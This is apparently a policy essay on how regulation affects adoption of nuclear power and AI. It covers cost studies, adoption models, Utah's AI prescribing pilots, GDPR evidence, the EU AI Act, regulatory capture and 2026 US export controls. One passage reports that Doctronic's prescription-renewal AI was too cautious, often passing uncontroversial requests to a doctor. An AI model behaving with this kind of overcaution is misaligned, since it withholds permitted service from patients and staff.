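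Regulation's share of the shortfall is harder to determine. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) compared 46 reactors with 116 coal units that American utilities finished between 1971 and 1978. After inflation, the cost per unit of capacity rose 142% for nuclear and 68% for coal. Komanoff attributed most of the nuclear increase to safety standards, which grew stricter as the industry expanded and engineers discovered new ways for reactors to fail. The coal plants show that much of such an increase can occur without nuclear rules, although they faced new pollution rules of their own.

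Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues broke the costs down further in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). Indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and falling productivity on the sites were two of several causes. They are hard to separate, because workers are less productive when they have to tear out installed pipes to meet a new rule.

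Other countries had different results with the same basic technology. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Its figures leave out interest during construction, which increases with delays. Costs rose much less in several of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so licensing alone cannot explain why American plants became so expensive.

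American utilities had also lost interest in new reactors before the worst of the cost increases. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. In response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to half-built plants, which raised costs.

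Accidents also led voters and governments to stop nuclear power directly. Italy shut down its reactors after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its plants, though they had valid licences and good safety records. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. These deaths resulted from excessive caution by the public and its elected leaders, not from a slow licensing office.

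A flawed product can also turn people against sound products of the same kind, so a review that prevents one accident may preserve the benefits of a whole industry. In the worked example, this would apply if one notorious failure led hospitals to abandon all scan readers.

France complicates the claim that central control slows adoption. From 1974 the French government planned a large nuclear programme, and a state-owned company built more than 50 reactors to a few standard designs. They came to supply about three quarters of the country's electricity. Arnulf Grubler found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010) that costs rose there too, though far less than in the United States. France had about as much central control as any democracy has had over an energy source, and it adopted nuclear power faster than almost any other country. But it had no independent safety regulator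 until 2006, so its experience is weak evidence about the effects of prior approval. The results of central control depend heavily on whether the government wants to build reactors or mainly wants to prevent accidents.

### When slow adoption is best

Delay can also produce information. The previous section described "option value" as a reason not to pass rules too early, and economists have used the same idea to argue for holding back the technology itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast a well-informed government would let an economy switch to a technology that might prove dangerous.

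In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden potential for disaster. If the disaster comes, it damages every sector that uses the technology, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention secondary schools, which might be unable to stop pupils using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

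Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but each year without it makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the government initially puts the risk at 20%, and if the disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from being caught by the disaster. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

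*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *h*)]

*N* is the sector's output with the new technology and *O* is its output with the old one, so the left side is the gain. On the right, μ is the current estimate of the risk, λ is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The term in square brackets is the value of everything the sector would lose from then on. It depends on the damage δ (as a multiple of the sector's output), the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates *g* of the old technology and *h* of the new one.

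Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 4% discount rate, 2% annual growth for the old technology, a one-half chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, no sector switches to it under their formula for about 18 years. Only around 3% of sectors have switched by year 20, and the last ones switch after about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

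When the damage from a technology is larger than the sector's output, faster growth in the technology's abilities calls for slower adoption. One reason is that the damage grows along with those abilities. Another is that fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though still not all at once.

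Several of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions favor waiting. In their numerical example, the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, so early adopters gain almost nothing. That would not be true of a scan reader that saves 1,000 lives a year from the first day. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more or make the disaster more likely, and say their conclusions should be "interpreted with caution".

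Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if people can stop using it afterwards. The model formalizes Wildavsky's argument for trial and error. The choice between the two models depends on the harm. A hospital learns that software misreads blurry scans by using it on them, but finding out whether an AI agent can break into a power grid doesn't require widespread deployment.

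Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to decide for themselves adopt the technology too early, because they count the damage to their own business and ignore much of the damage to everyone else. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first, as when AI-written disinformation is profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct both problems, but the government would need to know the possible damage in every sector, which is the sort of knowledge Hayek thought it could not have. A cruder policy that requires less knowledge is to let low-risk sectors do as they like and bar high-risk ones until more time has passed without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy always does better than leaving firms alone, though a real government could still misjudge which sectors to bar.

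Other models lead to different policies. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who does not know how developers learn about risks and cannot trust them to report what they find. They find that the policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on experimentation. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand "in many scenarios", depending on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. Liability works less well in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

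### Approval in stages

A regulator can let a few people use a product under close supervision, then relax the supervision as the results come in. This is a middle course between a two-year wait and no review. If the tool in the worked example went to a tenth of patients for one year and to everyone after that, 900 people would die because of the delay instead of 2,000, and a flaw that appeared in the first year would affect only a tenth as many people as it would with no review.

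In 2024 Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. One such test began in October 2026, when Nolla Health started a pilot in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces with a phone, and receive a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of AI prescribing. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor checks every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the final stage, a doctor reviews a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human. The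 first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious harm to any patient, and the state's written permission.

The pilot is still a form of prior approval, since Nolla needed the state's consent to start. But the company could reach the final stage in about three months, and the state collects evidence from actual patients during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement* with the company (2026) lasts twelve months and forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. That clause fills part of a gap in the law. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts have not yet worked out whether an AI company bears the responsibility that a prescribing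 doctor normally would.

The tests for moving on can catch common problems but not rare ones. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 patients would have a 61% chance of including no such case. That risk is tolerable for acne, where the treatments are mild and doctors have decades of experience with them. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, because the doctors may be wrong and the 5% of disagreements may include the most dangerous cases.

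An earlier pilot in Utah carries more risk. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs, under a similar plan in which doctors at first check every renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving each renewal.

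Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, gave the medical objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, and Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. At that point the only published study of Doctronic's technology was by the company's own scientists and covered diagnoses, not renewals. The AI had agreed with doctors in 80% of 500 cases. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said the system had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial requests to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that the first results suggested the programme was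 working.

After doctors raised safety concerns, the state and Doctronic took several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. They could correct the mistake because the company runs the software itself and patients can go back to their doctors. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so any staged testing would have to come before the release.

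## Measured effects of regulation on innovation and AI adoption

No international AI regulator exists, so nobody has measured how one would affect adoption. The closest comparison is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which sets the same rules for many countries, although national authorities enforce them. Companies must have a legal basis, often the user's consent, for using personal data, or they risk fines of up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and it took effect on 25 May 2018, so economists can compare firms before and after that date.

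### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

Few people missed the apps that disappeared, which together had about 3% of the market. Janßen and colleagues think the bigger loss was in apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, the law's added costs would have stopped only the weak ones. It seems that nobody could tell in advance what people would want, so the law stopped future hits along with failures. In the paper's model, consumers eventually lose 32% of the benefit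 they get from apps.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group, since the law covers any developer with European users, wherever the developer is based. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with those in six distant countries, including India and Japan. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of the European apps disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. They interpreted the similar rates as a sign of the law's reach beyond Europe, but a cause unrelated to Europe could have produced the same numbers.

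Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google removed most of the apps that disappeared from its store around the time the GDPR took effect. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it then began the first large removal of apps in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear from Google's store, which is consistent with an effect of the privacy law, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

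The criticism weakens the figure for lost apps more than the figure for new ones. New apps on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which a clear-out at Google cannot explain. Apple had its own campaign against copycat and template apps from 2017, though, so the law may not explain all of that fall either. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered developers still in business, so it probably misses some of the worst cases. The law almost certainly deprived Europeans of some useful apps, but the 32% loss is much less certain.

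The privacy gains were modest. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% afterwards, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), on which Kollnig and Binns also worked, found about as many tracking companies in the average Play Store app in 2020 as in 2017. About 70% of apps sent data to such companies as soon as they were first opened, and fewer than 10% asked for the consent the law requires. Many developers therefore ignored the law, which limited both its benefits and its costs. Janßen and colleagues estimated a cost without putting a value on the privacy users gained, so governments would still need to weigh the two.

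### Investors and web suppliers

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares how venture capital investment in young companies changed in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was larger for companies that relied heavily on data (about 31%) and for early-stage deals (34%). It was also larger in the first six months after the law took effect than in the next six.

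Comparing Europe with America can overstate Europe's loss, because the two compete for the same investors. If each has 100 deals a month and ten move from Europe to America, Europe falls by 18% relative to America (90 deals against 110), although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. The study also ends less than a year after the law took effect, when investors were still guessing how authorities would enforce it. Jia and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty was one cause of the decline, because authorities in different member states might interpret the law differently.

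Another weakness is that European investment might have been slowing for reasons unrelated to privacy. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addressed this by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little, since a general European slump should affect both. Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries, relative to the others. American investors also led fewer deals. This is better evidence that the law itself deterred investors, though it covers only one kind of deal.

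The law also changed which companies supplied services to websites. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, perhaps because websites became less cautious when regulators did not impose large fines. The changes did last among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

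Brookings cites a study of 61 countries that found a similar pattern. Firms that depended heavily on EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT providers had no significant decline. A lawyer or a data protection officer costs a small firm a much larger share of its revenue than a large one, so a privacy law can favour large firms even if none of them lobbied for it.

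### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law gives economists a better comparison. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees avoids these duties but is otherwise much like a firm with 51. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses tax records and patents for 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007 to study how the threshold affects invention.

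In these data, the share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it drops. Beyond 50 it rises again, but more slowly. Aghion and colleagues found no such change of slope in British or American data.

They then tested how firms respond when demand in their export markets grows. A French firm that already exports cars to China, for example, gains when Chinese demand for imported cars rises, which the firm did nothing to cause. Among about 20,600 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have passed up chances to grow because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

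The effect falls almost entirely on small improvements. Suppose a firm with 49 workers thinks of a better hinge that would bring in enough orders to hire two more people. It would have to pay for a works council and the other requirements that start at 50 employees in return for a slightly larger business, so it may not develop the hinge. If it invents something that would let it grow to 100 workers, the same costs are small compared with the profit. The data fit this reasoning. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the drop in patenting just below 50 employees is barely visible. A separate measure, based on how much a patent's wording differs from earlier patents, gives similar results.

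Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Allowing for the two kinds of invention reduces the loss to 5.3%. These totals depend on a model of the whole economy, so they are less certain than the drop itself. The model also includes only the costs of the rules, not the value of safer workplaces or of workers having a say. An earlier comparison of countries by Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney found the reverse pattern, with strict job protection reducing radical inventions but not small ones.

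The French rules are not about technology, but the result matters for AI laws that exempt small firms. An exemption spares a start-up the cost of compliance but also gives it a reason to stay small. Legislators can weaken that incentive by phasing duties in as a firm grows, so that no single new employee or customer triggers all of them.

### How many firms use AI

Official AI adoption rates look similar in the EU and the United States, but the surveys measure different things. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. The US Census Bureau asks firms with any employees, most of which have fewer than ten, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The wording of the question also affects the rate. In late 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used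 in any business function, and the rate rose from about 10% to about 17%.

The best comparison between countries is *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the four research teams used identical questions. In the table, that survey's national rates come from ITPro, and Eurostat's come from The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The Eurobarometer figure, from The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), also includes "algorithmic management", software that helps managers schedule or assess staff and may involve no AI.

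| Survey | Firms and uses it counts | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more employees, any listed AI technology | 2025 | 20% |
| US Census Bureau | US firms with employees, any use in the past two weeks | Around January 2026 | About 18% |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Executives' reports, identical questions | November 2025 to January 2026 | US 78%, UK 71%, Germany 65%, Australia 59% |
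| Eurobarometer | Small and mid-sized EU firms, AI or algorithmic management | October 2026 | 42% |

Germany's adoption rate is 65% in the executive survey but only about a quarter in Eurostat's, because the two surveys define adoption differently. Most of the gap between the American 78% and the EU's 20% also comes from the choice of survey.

The United States leads in the four-country survey, as opponents of regulation would expect, but the rest of the ranking fits their view less well. Britain, which kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, is only six points ahead of Germany. Australia, which has a weaker privacy law and no AI act, comes last. Four countries are too few to settle the question, and the reported "use" may amount to very little. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and over 80% of firms reported no effect on jobs or productivity in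 the previous three years.

The differences within the EU are much larger. Eurostat's rate is 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, although both countries are subject to the GDPR and the AI Act. EU law might lower adoption in every member state, but it cannot explain why Danish firms are eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that small firms lag behind large ones in every European country it examines. Compliance costs could contribute to that gap, but so could a shortage of staff who know how to use the tools.

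### Which rules go with low adoption

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked for national rules that might explain such gaps, using data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Comparing strict and lax countries directly would confuse the effects of regulation with those of wealth, culture and many other differences, so they checked whether each rule mattered most in the industries it should affect most. For instance, if strict rules on hiring and firing discourage AI adoption, the gap between strict and lax countries should be widest in industries where workers often change jobs.

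Cette and colleagues found this pattern for job protection. They also found less AI use where regulation limits competition among suppliers of energy, transport and business services, and where countries regulate digital markets more heavily. The result on digital markets is the closest to the argument about AI but the least certain. It uses a 2018 index, covering areas such as merger control and access to data, on which the countries barely differed. They call this result only indicative. Industries that had invested more in management and computer training used more AI.

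The survey also covered obstacles to using AI. From 2021 to 2024, industries with more worries about law, ethics and privacy used AI less extensively. By 2025 that link had disappeared, and low use was instead associated with missing expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and a belief that AI was of no use to the business. Legal worries had become more common by then, perhaps because firms discover legal problems only when they start using AI. All these results are associations, but they suggest that governments that want firms to use more AI should examine labour law and training at least as closely as technology law.

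Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, showed randomly chosen American managers information about possible AI regulations. Those managers were less inclined to adopt AI than managers who had not read it. But they were reacting to a few paragraphs on a screen, whereas a real firm would have time to ask what the rules required and whether competitors were complying.

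Italy provided a rare test of an outright ban. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily work of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using more than 36,000 accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. During the ban, experienced programmers in Italy got less done on routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code than before, possibly because they had been spending a lot of time on ChatGPT answers that did not work.

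An early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban, but the later version that replaced it has the mixed result. The draft also found that Italians quickly turned to software that hides a user's location, so the ban never fully blocked access. The study covers only a short period and one early chatbot, and programmers now rely on AI far more, so a ban today would probably disrupt their work more. It also measures only code, not effects on personal data, which the Italian authority was trying to protect.

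### What the EU AI Act costs

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and leaves most software alone. The expensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers must manage risks, document how the system works, check the quality of its data, and arrange for human oversight.

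When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verifying compliance to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission also expected an organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Those figures leave out the largest cost for a newcomer. The study behind the Commission's forecast estimated that setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures that the law requires, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that has none. That exceeds the entire revenue of a firm that sells a single system for €170,000, but spread over a hundred sales it comes to about €2,000 to €3,300 per system. Makers of medical software already need such procedures under other laws, so they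 would pay much less than a start-up that makes software for screening job applicants.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated a far higher cost in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), €31 billion over five years, along with a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had wrongly applied their figure of 17% in added costs to AI spending in general. The figure was for high-risk systems from firms that had none of the required practices in place. If high-risk systems make up a tenth of spending, a 17% surcharge on them adds 1.7% to the total.

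Nobody can yet check these forecasts against experience, because the high-risk duties have not begun. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The original Act included medical devices, such as the scan reader, in the second group. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

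The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets requirements for AI systems, such as adequate accuracy, and relies on European standards bodies to work out how companies can test for them. Those bodies missed their deadline in 2025, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they could find out what compliance involved. The Commission was also under political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

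The high-risk duties could have affected 2025 adoption rates only through firms' expectations. Brookings argues that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment more consistently than regulation itself does, especially among small firms. On that view, the Omnibus spared companies from obeying unfinished rules but left them with another 16 months of uncertainty, and it may have led them to expect further delays. A company that spent money early to meet the original deadline has reason to wait next time.

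### Other explanations for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's digital laws are not the main reason it has so few large technology companies. Part of her argument is that Europe fell behind while its digital regulation was light. Google and Amazon were founded in the 1990s and Facebook in 2004, long before the GDPR. In 2000 the EU adopted a law that protected internet companies from liability for what their users posted, much as American law did.

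Bradford offers four other causes. An expanding European start-up faces many languages and different national tax, company and consumer laws, while an American one starts with a single huge market. European companies depend on banks, which are reluctant to lend to firms without profits or collateral, and Europe has less venture capital. Bankruptcy law in many European countries has been harsh on founders who fail, so fewer people take the risk. The United States has also attracted more talented migrants, who helped found more than half of its start-ups worth over a billion dollars.

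The difference in capital is large enough to matter. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%. If the GDPR cut funding for European start-ups by 26%, the same proportion as the fall in deals that Jia and colleagues found, reversing that cut would raise Europe's share from 5% to about 7%. The law may well have widened the gap, but most of the gap would remain without it.

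Draghi blames regulation more than Bradford does. He counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Bradford considers several plausible causes but doesn't measure how much each contributes. She also studies the creation of technology companies, which is only loosely connected to whether a bakery or a hospital uses AI. American firms have to obey the GDPR when they serve Europeans, which supports her argument, but they could first grow large at home without it.

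Bradford argues only against blaming digital regulation, since the bankruptcy and migration rules she blames instead are also laws. Her point about the fragmented market suggests that Europe has too little central authority in some areas. A single set of EU-wide company rules would take power from national governments and would probably help start-ups grow.

### High adoption under strict governments

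Strong central control does not always prevent AI adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%, followed by Singapore with 61%. France had 44%, Spain 42% and the United States 28%. Microsoft bases these figures on its own usage data, adjusted for factors such as its market share and internet access, so small differences mean little. But France, where both the GDPR and the AI Act apply, was 16 percentage points ahead of the United States.

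The United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy, has had a minister for AI since 2017, and state-backed companies lead its AI industry. Singapore's government also steers its economy closely, though its guidance on AI is mostly voluntary. Both governments use their power to promote AI, much as France once did with nuclear reactors. But both countries are also rich and well connected and have many foreign professionals, so people there might use a lot of AI under almost any government.

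China is harder for opponents of prior approval to explain. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register most public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before release. China's official internet information centre nevertheless counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate is lower, at about 16% of working-age people, probably because its data miss much of the use of Chinese products, but that is still well over 100 million people.

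A defender of the New Delhi speech could answer that Kratsios was talking about a brighter future, which user counts do not measure. The Chinese assessment checks, among other things, that a chatbot will not say what the Communist Party forbids, and the user count would include a student who asks it about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and gets no answer.

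## Capture, entrenched firms and misuse of state power

A permit can serve people other than the public it is meant to protect, as China's chatbot assessment serves the Communist Party. Economists who study democracies have worried more about rules that serve the companies they regulate.

### How firms come to shape the rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. It can happen without bribery because the benefits of a rule often go to a few firms while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a ban on new airlines costs 50 million passengers £2 a year each and brings five airlines an extra £20 million each. The airlines will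 pay lobbyists to defend the ban, but few passengers will give up an afternoon to save £2.

Stigler pointed out that the American agency in charge of airlines had not allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete.

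Capture can be undone, though. In 1978 Congress opened the airline industry to new carriers over the objections of most of the big airlines. Stigler accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whisky, hurt the industry they cover, but he thought these were exceptions.

Fear of capture has already shaped American AI policy. According to Axios' *Scoop*, David Sacks made sure that the executive order of 2 June 2026 on testing AI models did not include a licensing system, because he thought licensing would lead to capture by the biggest laboratories. The heads of some AI companies do ask for oversight, including at the UN. Their requests may look suspicious in light of Stigler's argument that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

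But large companies also lobby for weaker rules. Officials reportedly cut the testing period in the same order from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House. So companies can shape a voluntary scheme as well as a licensing one.

Capture can also slow adoption when the firms or professions that AI competes with influence the rules. Stigler's paper covers occupational licensing, in which members of a profession often help decide who may practise it. The Utah medical board asked the state to suspend AI prescription renewals. Its members had sensible worries about blood thinners, but doctors also earn money from the visits that the software would replace. It is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the doctors themselves, to tell which motive mattered more.

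### A fixed cost and two firms

Suppose a new law costs every AI developer £1 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of £5 million, and 0.02% for a company with revenue of £5 billion. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the start-up goes from a profit of £500,000 to a loss of £500,000, while the large company's profit falls from £500 million to £499 million.

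The large company may even profit from the law. If three such start-ups close and their customers switch to it, it gains £15 million in sales. At the same profit margin, that yields £1.5 million in profit, which is more than the law costs it. A large company's support for a strict law is therefore weak evidence that the law is good.

The GDPR measurably hurt small technology firms more than large ones. If central control of AI had the same effect, hospitals and shops that want to use AI would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and they might lose products for small markets, such as speech recognition in Welsh.

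The argument is weaker for frontier models. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, so another £1 million would hardly affect who can afford to compete. Some compliance costs, such as investigating complaints, also grow with sales, and these don't favour large firms in the same way.

### Officials who use control for other purposes

A third danger is that officials who control access to a technology may use that control for unauthorized purposes. Thierer (2023) gave an early version of this warning in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe had proposed that governments track the computing power developers use for large models. Thierer replied that a tracking system might not prevent the catastrophe but would make possible "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement.

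Part of his reasoning is that the same research and computers serve both good and bad purposes. Inspectors would have to watch scientists constantly to know which purpose they intended, and scientists who feared losing trade secrets might give up useful work. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that he called the necessary surveillance "Orwellian".

Supporters of such policies accept some of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that badly designed controls on computing carry significant risks to privacy and could centralise power, and suggests guardrails. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so a government could also limit tracking to the largest data centres, without inspecting personal computers.

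Thierer's second prediction, which received less attention, was that broad export controls on AI could hurt American companies more than foreign adversaries. He wanted any controls to be narrow and aimed at hostile states. In June 2026 the American government imposed a control that covered citizens of every other country, including allies. It could enforce the control without a surveillance system because a single company ran the models and could switch them off.

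### The export controls of June 2026

The company was Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the government. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No American company had received the label before, according to Chatham House, and the two sides were still in court in early July. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use one of the company's models in cyber operations.

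On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. Reported weaknesses in the safeguards alarmed the administration. It asked Anthropic to hold the models back, but Anthropic refused.

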